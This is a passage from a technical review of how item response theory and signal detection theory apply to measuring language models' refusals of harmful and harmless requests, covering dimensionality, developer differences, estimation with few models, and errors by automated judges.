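| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 2PL with a minimum chance of refusal | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| Rasch: standard, contextual, copyright | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| 2PL: standard, contextual, copyright | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| 2PL: seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

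The fall from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the evidence against a single θ. A 2PL with equal discriminations is a Rasch model, so the one-dimensional 2PL should fit the training responses at least as well as the Rasch model does. The audit's figures imply that it fitted them much worse, probably because the fitting procedure failed to find good values for it. Comparing the two Rasch models is fairer, and the typical probability then rises from 72% to 77%. This improvement is smaller but hard to dismiss, since the three-dimensional 2PL also beat the best one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data.

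Copyright accounts for much of the improvement. The standard and contextual θs correlated at 0.785, but the copyright θ correlated at only 0.451 with the standard θ and 0.603 with the contextual θ. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that can't reproduce a song's lyrics from memory will therefore pass even if it has no tendency to refuse.

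With the copyright requests removed, log-loss was 0.293 for the one-dimensional model and 0.278 for the two-dimensional model. The two-dimensional model had the lower log-loss in all five splits, so standard and contextual requests seem to measure slightly different things. But the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome rises by only about one percentage point, from 75% to 76%, so ignoring the distinction would lose little predictive accuracy.

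### How far the results conflict

The findings of "one dimension" and "three factors" don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different requests and different tests. The audit's strongest evidence for a separate dimension comes from copyright requests. MultiJail's harm categories do not include copyright, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues presumably left it out of the August study too, since they kept 296 HarmBench requests, 196 of them standard.

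The ten-language study tested whether the first dimension was much larger than the second, while the audit tested whether a second dimension improved predictions at all. Both can be true. By the formula above, a test split equally between two traits with a correlation of 0.785 would have an eigenvalue ratio of about 8.3, so the standard and contextual traits would easily have passed the ten-language study's threshold of 3.

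The August study and the audit also agree on less than their similar labels suggest. In the August study, "contextual harm" is the factor shared by AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and most of AdvBench consists of short, direct requests. In the audit, "contextual" refers to HarmBench requests with a scenario around them. The August study placed all of HarmBench on a different factor, so neither result replicates the other.

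The pools of models differ too. A trait shows up as a dimension only if the models in the study vary on it. The August study's models ranged from about a billion to about a trillion parameters, and a wider pool can reveal differences that do not exist among 16 models from five large developers.

Together, the results support using a single θ for direct requests in ordinary harm categories, provided it isn't treated as a measure of general safety. Copyright requests need their own score. Contextual requests are a borderline case that matters for paraphrases, because rewording can turn a direct request into a contextual one. If the direct and contextual θs each have a standard deviation of 1 across models, their correlation of 0.785 implies that the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.66. At a discrimination of 1.5, a difference of that size shifts the number inside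 σ by about 1, as much as the model-by-phrasing interaction assumed in an earlier example (ω = 1). The shift would be in the same direction for all of a model's contextual phrasings.

### Differences between developers

If a single θ captured a model's tendency to refuse, two models with the same θ would have the same chance of refusing any given request, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues looked for exceptions, which are a form of differential item functioning, by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by θ and compared the two developers' odds of passing each request within each band. To account for testing 398 requests at once, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences and flagged a request only if its gap exceeded the largest gap in almost every simulated dataset.

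Matching models on a single θ flagged 13 requests. Only one of these was still flagged when models were matched on separate θs for standard, contextual and copyright requests. A second method, which did not use bands, flagged 17 requests with the single θ and 2 with the separate θs.

A single θ can create such flags by combining different traits. Suppose one developer's models are unusually good at withholding copyrighted text but average otherwise. Their θ will be somewhat above average, so they will seem to do better than it predicts on copyright requests and worse on the others. Matching models on a copyright θ removes both discrepancies.

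However, narrower matching can hide real differences. If every Anthropic model were stricter about copyright, the copyright θ would account for that strictness and no single request would stand out. Some flags also remained. With a more lenient cut-off applied to each request separately, the first method flagged 94 requests under the single θ and 50 under the three θs, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Two cybercrime requests stayed above the strict cut-off even when the researchers matched models within seven harm domains.

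The audit included just 11 Anthropic models, some of them closely related, so it can't establish how much the developers' models differ on particular requests once overall robustness is taken into account. The same tests flagged no requests when comparing closed models with open ones, even though closed models passed 78% of the time on average and open models 51%. Two groups can differ widely in average safety even when the requests have the same difficulties for both.

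### Robustness or general strictness?

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it is better at recognizing harm or because it is generally more reluctant to answer. A set of harmful requests cannot distinguish these causes, even if the set is perfectly one-dimensional.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, makes the distinction precise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the theory, which can be applied to refusals. Each request gives the model some evidence of harm, and the model refuses if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the distributions' standard deviation. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint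 between the averages, so a lower c means a stricter model.

If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(95%) = 1.64. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal with the same spread. Here are three invented models.

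| Model | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Y | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Z | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |

A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish X from Y, and it ranks Y above Z, although Z is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, where H is the rate of refusal on harmful requests. Raising d′ by 1 therefore has the same effect on H as lowering c by 0.5. A θ estimated only from harmful requests can't show whether a model refuses more because its d′ is higher or because its c is lower.

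In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this argument for testing with both kinds of request. In all 14 of their comparisons where refusal clearly changed on both kinds, it either rose on both or fell on both. If they had tested only harmful requests, about half of those changes would have looked like improvements in safety and the rest like deterioration.

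The same pattern appears across models. In the August study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model's θ on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench correlated with its θ on OR-Bench-Hard, where a high θ means answering harmless requests, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Squaring these correlations suggests that roughly half the variance in refusal θ is shared with over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore call the factor refusal strictness rather than safety.

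The other half might include real differences in sensitivity. The correlation could also be weaker for more typical harmless requests, because those in OR-Bench-Hard were chosen for sounding risky. A strict model may cause few problems for users who never ask anything that sounds dangerous.

### System prompts mostly change the criterion

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (November 2026) measured d′ and c for 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They wrote eight families of prompts, each in three degrees of explicitness, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

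The average criterion ranged from 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering to 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and every model was stricter with the second kind. Sensitivity varied less consistently, from 2.25 to 2.46. More explicit instructions lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363 but had no clear effect on sensitivity.

With sensitivity (d′) fixed at 2.35, lowering the response criterion (c) from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusal of harmful requests from 73% to 81% and refusal of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A tester who used only harmful requests would record the rise in harmful-request refusals as an increase in robustness.

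The models differed greatly in estimated sensitivity (d′), which ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) are uncertain because these three models received only 28 to 30 requests, most of them safe. Restricting all 13 models to the same 28 requests changed the d′ estimates, but prompts still affected the criterion more than sensitivity.

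The analysis also counted anything other than an explicit refusal, including clarifying questions and safe alternatives, as a failure to refuse. A model trained to give safe completions would therefore seem less sensitive and less strict than it is. For a refusal test of the kind described here, it would be better to calculate H from the absence of harmful compliance and F from refusals of harmless requests, and to state that the two no longer measure exactly the same act.

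Developers may choose where to set the threshold for refusing. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, models from the same developer had similar thresholds but varied in sensitivity. If refusals follow the same pattern, a difference in θ between two developers' models could reflect policy as much as ability to recognise harm.

### What to report beside θ

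A tester should report the model's refusal rate on harmless requests next to θ, measured with the same system prompt and settings, so that readers can calculate d′ and c. Averaging tests of harmful and harmless requests into one safety score would lose this information. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard so that higher was better on each, the average correlation between them was −0.18, which means that much of what they share would cancel out in an average.

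The harmless requests have to be difficult enough for models' refusal rates to differ clearly. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, while the range on a newer set, FalseReject, was 15.2% to 45.2%. Because d′ depends on both the harmful and the harmless requests, a value calculated with XSTest can't be compared with one calculated with FalseReject.

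Testers should also count requests blocked by a separate filter separately from refusals written by the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, the same study found that a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The combined rate is right for describing the product, but it is a poor measure of the model's own criterion.

Finally, anyone reporting θ should describe the requests used to estimate it and give evidence that one dimension fits them. If the test includes copyright requests or long scenarios, the tester should estimate separate θs and report the correlations between them. If the test uses paraphrases, the tester should label each phrasing as direct or contextual, so that readers don't mistake a model's weakness on scenarios for random variation between wordings.

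## Can the estimates be trusted when few models have been tested?

Exam boards often estimate a question's difficulty and discrimination from thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 language models, and the ten-language study tested 16. Both studies used far more requests than models, and many of the models were closely related.

### How researchers fit the 2PL

A direct way to find the most probable values of θ, a and b is to alternate between finding the best θ for each model with a and b held fixed, and finding the best a and b for each request with the θs held fixed. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use this method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and warn that it can settle on values that aren't the best overall.

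Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used *marginal maximum likelihood*, which estimates a and b without first estimating any θ. For each model, it averages the probability of that model's labels over all possible values of θ, weighted by a standard normal distribution φ:

P(labels of model m) = ∫ ∏ P(label on request i | θ, a_i, b_i) φ(θ) dθ

The computer chooses the a and b of every request to maximise the product of these probabilities across models, then estimates each θ. This method assumes that θ is roughly normally distributed. Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which estimates were less reliable when abilities were not normally distributed or when there were too few models relative to questions.

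Analysts can also add *priors*, distributions describing how plausible each value is before any data are collected. Combining the priors with the data gives a *posterior* distribution. Programs such as Stan draw thousands of samples from the posterior, which can be slow for a large grid. *Variational inference* instead assumes the posterior has a simple shape, often a separate normal distribution for each parameter, and adjusts that shape to fit. This makes it faster, but the resulting intervals are often too narrow.

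The fitting method can change the results. Spagliardi and colleagues and the HarmBench audit both used variational inference in the py-irt package. Dhar and colleagues, who had about 100 models, found that the prior overwhelmed the data when they fitted the 2PL this way, so they searched directly for the most probable parameter values instead. The same problem may explain why the audit's one-dimensional 2PL predicted responses worse than the simpler Rasch model. The audit kept the best of 20 random starts for each fit, which protects against an unlucky starting point but not against a poor approximation.

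### Why a few models are not enough

Suppose four models have θ = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two most robust refuse a certain request. With b = 0, the probability of these labels is 26% when a = 1, 77% when a = 4 and almost 100% when a = 20. Increasing the discrimination a always improves the fit, so its estimate has no upper limit.

This happens whenever a request divides the models perfectly by robustness, which occurs by chance more often when there are few models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their eight benchmarks without priors, the fits for most of them reached the limit on computing steps before the estimates settled.

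Estimates of extreme difficulties are also unstable. If every model refuses a request, its estimated b can fall without limit. If all but one refuse it, the estimate depends largely on which model failed. The table gives the approximate standard error of b for a request with a = 1.5, assuming that θ is normally distributed and that the analyst knows a and every θ.

| Number of models | Standard error when b = 0 | Standard error when b = −3 |
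|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The real errors are larger, because a and θ are also uncertain.

A prior on a keeps its estimate from growing without limit. In the example with four models, a log-normal prior like the one Spagliardi and colleagues used, with a median of 1, makes a ≈ 0.9 the most probable value. This estimate is reasonable, but it comes mostly from the prior.

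Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much their priors helped. They randomly split the models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half, and took the 25 requests with the highest discriminations in one half. When the 2PL was fitted without priors, these requests kept on average only 28% of their discrimination in the other half for AdvBench and 38% for HarmBench. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept (−ab), they kept 68% for AdvBench and 76% for HarmBench.

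Some loss is inevitable, because picking the 25 highest estimates favours those inflated by chance. But losing about two-thirds means an unregularised fit is a poor guide to which requests are most informative. The improvement with priors is harder to interpret, because a prior strong enough to force every discrimination to equal 1 would give perfect retention but no information about the requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, which makes this less of a concern, but retention should still be reported with a test of prediction.

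With few models, it may be better to give all requests the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence against this restriction using likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether discriminations differ. But equal discriminations scored better on seven of their eight benchmarks under BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. The discriminations probably differ, but there may be too few models to estimate each one. Dhar and colleagues also found that choosing questions by discrimination as well as difficulty made rankings of unseen models less accurate.

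### Related models

Standard errors for a and b are usually calculated as if the models were independent of one another. Takayama and Shimizu point out that related models violate this assumption, and that their own standard errors don't correct for it.

Suppose a pool has eight models from each of ten developers. If the deviations from the fitted 2PL on a given request have a correlation of 0.5 between any two models from the same developer, the 80 models provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones (80/(1 + 7 × 0.5)). Standard errors that ignore this correlation would be too small by a factor of about 2.1.

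Real pools of models are also uneven. Of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models, 36 were Alibaba's Qwen models. In a separate check on 16 models, two entries under different names seemed to be the same model. Their stability test split the models into random halves, so each half would usually have contained close relatives of models in the other. The retention of 68% and 76% may therefore be higher than it would be for a pool of models from new developers.

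An analyst could calculate more realistic standard errors by resampling whole developers instead of individual models, although this works poorly with only five developers. Stewart and colleagues warn that good predictions do not show that a fit to a small pool of related models has recovered the right parameters. With this warning, they cite a 2026 article by Preston Botter, who co-wrote the audit, on open problems in using language model benchmarks as measuring instruments. They also treat uncertainty in comparisons between small groups of models as an unsolved problem.

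### How many repeats?

Repeating each prompt reduces the noise from sampling a model's responses. To choose the number of repeats for the ten-language study, Zhang, Patel and colleagues simulated responses that depended on a single trait and measured how much of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the simulated models differed most. That share was 24% with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. They chose ten as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

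These figures are about what we would expect from averaging. If the trait accounts for 24% of the variance with one response, the noise variance is about 3.2 times the trait variance. Averaging ten responses divides the noise variance by ten, so the trait's share rises to 1/(1 + 0.32), or 76%. With thirty responses, it is about 90%. A weak first component in a test with one response per prompt therefore isn't good evidence that the test measures several traits.

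But repeated queries can't replace additional models, because querying the same model again reduces noise without adding an independent test-taker, as Takayama and Shimizu note. Repeating a prompt also leaves the interaction u in the family model unchanged. With 16 models, a = 1.5 and ω = 1, this interaction alone gives the estimated difficulty of a phrasing a standard error of about 0.17.

### Scores near the ceiling

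Among the 67 models with safety scores above 0.95 on the adversarial dialogues, θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as an advantage of item response theory, because safety scores barely distinguish these models.

The models at the two ends gave 43 and 1 harmful responses, and the 95% intervals for their underlying rates are about 3.1% to 5.8% and 0.003% to 0.6%. In log-odds of a safe response, which is the scale of the number inside σ, these intervals become 2.8 to 3.4 and 5.2 to 10.6. The second model is clearly safer, but the data put hardly any upper limit on how much safer it is.

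The prior provides that limit. Spagliardi and colleagues took the most probable value of θ under a standard normal prior, which satisfies

θ = Σ a_i(x_i − P_i),

where x_i is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and P_i is the predicted probability of a safe response. The table shows the effect of this prior on an invented test of 1,000 identical requests with a = 1 and b = −2.

| Harmful responses | θ without a prior | θ with the prior |
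|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 0 | infinite | 3.6 |

The prior has little effect on the estimate for a model with 43 harmful responses, but it determines the estimate for a model with none. That estimate also depends on the length of the test. A model with no harmful responses to only 100 of these requests would get a θ of 1.9 instead of 3.6. However, the prior makes the estimate less sensitive to single labels. A second harmful response lowers θ by 0.7 without the prior but by only 0.2 with it.

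The published estimates are 1.19 for 43 harmful responses and 6.06 for one. The prior can't explain this wide gap, because it pulls both estimates towards zero, and the higher one more strongly. In the invented test, it reduces the gap between the same two counts from 3.8 to 2.3. No set of 1,000 identical requests could give both published estimates under the same prior, so the published gap must depend on how the fitted curves differ between requests.

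Those curves are based on little data at the top of the scale. The 67 models each gave fewer than 50 harmful responses, so each request received an average of at most 3.3 harmful responses from all 67 combined. With so few harmful responses, the shape of a curve between θ = 1 and θ = 6 depends largely on the priors on a and b and the assumption that the curve is logistic. The fit also used the variational method that Dhar and colleagues found unreliable for the 2PL.

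The 67 models' order is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them, and even the order is uncertain for models that differ by only a few harmful responses. The standard error that Spagliardi and colleagues calculate doesn't include all of this uncertainty, because the formula treats a and b as known:

SE(θ) = 1/√(1 + Σ a_i²P_i(1 − P_i)).

For a model with no harmful responses in the invented test, it gives 0.47. That would suggest a fairly precise estimate, even though the labels are compatible with any higher θ. For models near the ceiling, testers should report the number of harmful responses next to θ, and use harder requests if they need to separate the models.

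### A developer with one model

A developer with only one model has to take a and b from a study of many models, and any errors in them carry over to θ. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that these parameters describe a request only relative to the models in the study. The parameters may therefore fit a newer model poorly.

The alternative is to give up the θ scale and estimate the model's harm probabilities directly. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe a hierarchical model of this kind for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each prompt has its own probability of success, p_i, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance v. The tester samples k responses to each of n prompts. The estimated average then has variance

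(μ − μ² − v)/(nk) + v/n.

Increasing k, the number of responses per request, shrinks the left-hand term, which comes from randomness in the responses. The right-hand term comes from differences between requests, so it shrinks only when more requests are added. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time on average across 400 requests, and v = 0.0625. The standard error is then 1.50 percentage points with one response per request, 1.28 with ten and 1.25 with an unlimited number.

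Zhang, Cai and Chen also show that this approach is equivalent to item response theory when there is only one language model. In an item response model with equal discriminations, p_i = σ(θ − b_i). Since θ is the same for every prompt, each value of p_i gives exactly one value of θ − b_i, so the two methods have the same maximum-likelihood estimates on different scales. For example, if a language model refuses a request in 18 of 20 responses, the estimate of p_i is 0.9 and the estimate of θ − b_i is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This result fits θ = 2.2 and b_i = 0 as well as it fits θ = 0 and b_i = −2.2. The equivalence also holds for the 2PL, where the data determine only a_i(θ − b_i).

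Item response theory therefore adds no information about a single model unless the difficulties come from elsewhere. But the hierarchical structure is still useful, because estimates for requests with few responses can draw on the others. It also extends naturally to phrasings. With K phrasings per request and R repeats of each, the variance of the average refusal rate becomes

V_request/n + V_phrasing/(nK) + V_repeat/(nKR),

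where each V is the variance from one source.

Zhang, Cai and Chen tested whether repeating prompts helps, using 50 responses to each prompt from four open-weight models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, they repeatedly drew between 1 and 20 of the 50 responses per prompt. Drawing more responses gave narrower intervals that still covered the score from all 50. Scores can also change with temperature. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8 on MuSR, a reasoning test, at temperature zero, but averaged 29.0 at 0.7. If refusals behave similarly, a developer should test at the temperature its users will get.

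### Testing the estimates

The analyst can check the 95% intervals for θ, a, b and s by simulation. The analyst chooses true values, generates labels for the same numbers of models, requests, phrasings and repeats as in the real test, fits the item response model, and counts how many intervals contain the true values. Takayama and Shimizu ran a related check with 100 simulated datasets per design, comparing the estimated standard errors with how much the estimates varied. With 100 datasets, the measured coverage of one interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 92% would still be compatible with a true coverage of 95%.

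The simulated models should be as closely related as the real ones and as tightly clustered near the maximum score. If the simulated data satisfy every assumption of the fitted model, good coverage mainly shows that the software works.

Researchers can test the predictions on real data. Inflated discriminations make predictions too confident, which log-loss is especially good at exposing. If a model gives a harmful response, the log-loss is 2.3 when the predicted chance of refusal was 90% and 6.9 when it was 99.9%, while the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to almost 1. Spagliardi and colleagues predicted safety rates for individual requests with a typical error of at most 0.04, but they predicted the same data they had fitted and say that this was not a calibration test.

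Which responses the analyst hides determines what the test can show.

| Hidden from the fit | Available for prediction | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Some phrasings of each request | θ, a, b and s | Whether s describes new wordings |
| Whole requests, with all their phrasings | θ and the spread of a, b and s across requests | Whether the results apply to other requests |
| All models from one developer | a, b and s, plus some responses to estimate θ | Whether requests work the same way for new models |

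The prediction for an unseen phrasing has to be the family average (90% in the earlier worked example), not the higher figure for the average phrasing (95%).

Predictions for an unseen request will be imprecise because its difficulty is unknown, but the analyst can still check whether a predicted interval for the average refusal rate over a set of new requests contains the observed rate. The ten-language study, the HarmBench audit and the two studies that shortened safety benchmarks do not report withholding all responses to any request when fitting their models.

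To test predictions for new models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a random quarter of their pool, and Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at a time. Both approaches could leave close relatives of the held-out models in the fitting data, which makes prediction easier. The ten-language study avoided this by holding out all of a developer's models together, and a plain average then predicted better than the fitted equation. A developer monitoring one model mainly needs good predictions for unseen phrasings, but a public leaderboard also requires item parameters that work for models from untested developers.

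## How do judging errors and changes of meaning distort the result?

Suppose a model gives a safe response to one phrasing of a request and an apparently harmful response to another. The wording may have changed the model's behaviour, but the judge may also have mislabelled one of the responses, the rewording may have changed what was requested, or the model may have recognised one of the prompts as a test. In the family model, each of the last three problems can inflate the phrasing spread s or the interaction u.

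### The judge has a prompt too

When the judge is a language model, the wording of its instructions affects the labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to 400 HarmBench requests and graded them all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using twelve versions of the judge's instructions. All twelve defined harm in the same way but differed in surface wording, whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether they gave the judge an expert persona.

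The same DeepSeek V3 responses received harmful-response rates from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Surface wording accounted for most of this range, since two judge prompts with the same structure and the same kind of persona gave 13.3% and 33.3%.

The choice of prompt can also change how models compare, because it affects some models' rates more than others. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

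Copyright requests seem to explain most of the instability. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts, but by at most 5.4 points in every other category. It is often debatable whether a loose paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. A refusal test without copyright requests would probably be much more stable, though 5 points is still larger than the average effect of most rewordings described earlier. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was right.

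Simpler judges can be much less accurate. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated judges with human labels on 1,361 responses. A program that searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it counted vague or incoherent responses as harmful if they contained no refusal. The HarmBench classifier overstated it by only 0.01. Keyword searches can also understate harmfulness. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tried and rejected one that labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

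### False alarms matter most in the tail

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, it adds at most one percentage point to a model's average harm rate. The error is larger when a tester tries 25 phrasings of each request and counts the request as failed if the judge flags any response. If the false flags are independent, a request that the model refuses every time still has a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, chance of being counted as failed. The model would appear to fail about 89 of 400 such requests.

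Missed harm usually matters less for this measure. If a request has several harmful phrasings, the judge has to catch only one of them.

The 22% figure is lower if the judge's errors cluster on certain requests. In a beta-binomial model, where each request has its own false-flag rate, it falls to about 12% if errors on two phrasings of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, and to about 4% if the correlation is 0.5. But clustered errors make particular requests look harder to refuse, so they bias the difficulty b more than the spread s.

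Judging each response several times doesn't remove the problem, because a judge that gets a response wrong tends to get it wrong again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten judgments of each item from each of seven open-weight models, which judged whether an answer matched a reference. On the balanced half of their benchmark, repeated judgments of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

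Different judges on a panel can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to adversarial prompts. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimously wrong. In one comparison, the attack that relied on the most attempts appeared most successful, but it became the least successful once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged responses that humans had confirmed as harmful.

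The title comes from the judges' average accuracy, which was only slightly above 50% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Judges should be more accurate on an ordinary refusal test. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which excluded most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. But the sample is fairly representative for someone looking for the worst of many phrasings, because that search also selects flagged responses.

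### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester can estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a subsample. Let f be the share of safe responses that the judge flags as harmful, and m the share of harmful responses that it misses. If the true harm rate is h, the judge will report

f + (1 − f − m)h.

Solving for h gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

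h = (reported rate − f)/(1 − f − m).

If the judge labels 5% of responses as harmful and m = 10%, the corrected rate is 4.5% when f = 1% but only 1.2% when f = 4%. When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on f, so the tester needs a precise estimate of f.

In one of their examples, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human labels for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That may be enough for a model that fails on 30% of requests, but it isn't enough to measure rare failures. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 200 safe responses, the 95% interval for f, the rate of such errors, runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The chance of at least one false flag in 25 phrasings could then be between 3% and 60%.

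It may take less work to have people check every flagged response. With 400 requests and 25 phrasings of each, a false-flag rate of 1% produces about 100 false flags, which a few people could read in a day. This would remove the false flags, except those the checkers miss. To estimate m, people would also have to label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed.

An item response model can include the same two error rates:

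P(judged safe) = m + (1 − f − m)σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i − e_ik) + u_mik).

The probability of a "safe" label now ranges from m to 1 − f. If the item response model omits these limits, judging errors near the top of the scale distort θ. With f = 1% and m = 10%, two language models with true harm probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% would have log-odds of a safe label of about 4.5 and 4.6, although their true log-odds of a safe response are 6.9 and 9.2.

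The minimum may explain why a third parameter improved the fit on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging of some requests acts like a minimum pass rate. A fourth parameter, which sets a maximum, never improved the fit on their eight benchmarks, but on several the fitting procedure failed to find the best values. Estimating f and m partly from human labels therefore seems safer than relying on the shape of the curves.

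Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small human-labelled set and a large set labelled only by the judge. They restrict each error rate to a range that the human labels make plausible, which prevents absurd estimates when human labels are few. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that let the judge's accuracy vary with its confidence. Their method estimates one model's failure rate, so to use it here, an analyst would replace that rate with the family model's curve.

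All these corrections can fail if the judge's accuracy depends on what it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures accuracy with Youden's J, which is 1 − f − m and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On the same biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using a single pair of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

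A judge could similarly be less accurate on some phrasings than on others, and a tester would mistake the difference for an effect of wording on the model. The canonical-prompt study checked this by comparing its judge with one human annotator on 185 responses. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 overall for harmful compliance, with 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixture of the two. The researchers describe this agreement as stable. With only 55 responses each in the Chinese and mixed-language groups, the comparison suggests there are no large differences but can't rule out small ones.

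### A separate set of parameters for each judge prompt

Instead of choosing one judge prompt, a tester can use several and model the differences. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do this with a *graded response model*, an item response model for ratings with several ordered levels. The probability that judge prompt p gives response j a rating of at least k is

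σ(α_p(η_j − β_pk)).

In a safety test, η_j would be how harmful response j is, which is the same for every judge prompt. The discrimination α_p describes how sharply judge prompt p separates more harmful responses from less harmful ones, and the thresholds β_pk describe how strict the prompt is. With only two labels, safe and harmful, each prompt has a single threshold.

Suppose two judge prompts both have α = 2, but the stricter one has a threshold of −0.5 and the other has a threshold of 0.5. The stricter prompt flags a borderline response (η = 0) 73% of the time, while the other flags it 27% of the time. They hardly differ on a clear refusal (η = −3), which the stricter prompt flags 0.7% of the time and the other 0.1%. This fits Zhang's results, where changing the judge prompt mattered most for copyright.

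Choi and colleagues fitted the model to ratings of summaries, dialogues and images, using prompts that differed in typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. Applying it to refusals would require a second layer, in which η_j depends on the model, the request and the phrasing.

They also treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability depends on how much the responses differ from one another as well as on the judge. In Zhu's simulations, a related reliability coefficient for a judge with an error rate of 4.72% ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the spread of the responses. An excellent judge could therefore have low reliability on a refusal test in which nearly every response is a clear refusal. Reporting f and m avoids this problem.

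Using a few judge prompts shows whether their wording matters but doesn't measure precisely how much. When Zhu simulated a study with three prompts, the estimates of the variance between prompts were right on average, but their standard deviation was as large as the true variance.

Strictness also changes when a developer updates the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) fitted a simpler model, with one strictness value for each judge, to more than 100,000 scores of student essays. Strictness shifted in all five comparisons between versions of a judge, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A tester who grades some phrasings before an update and others after it could mistake such a shift for an effect of wording, so it is best to store the responses and regrade them all with the new version.

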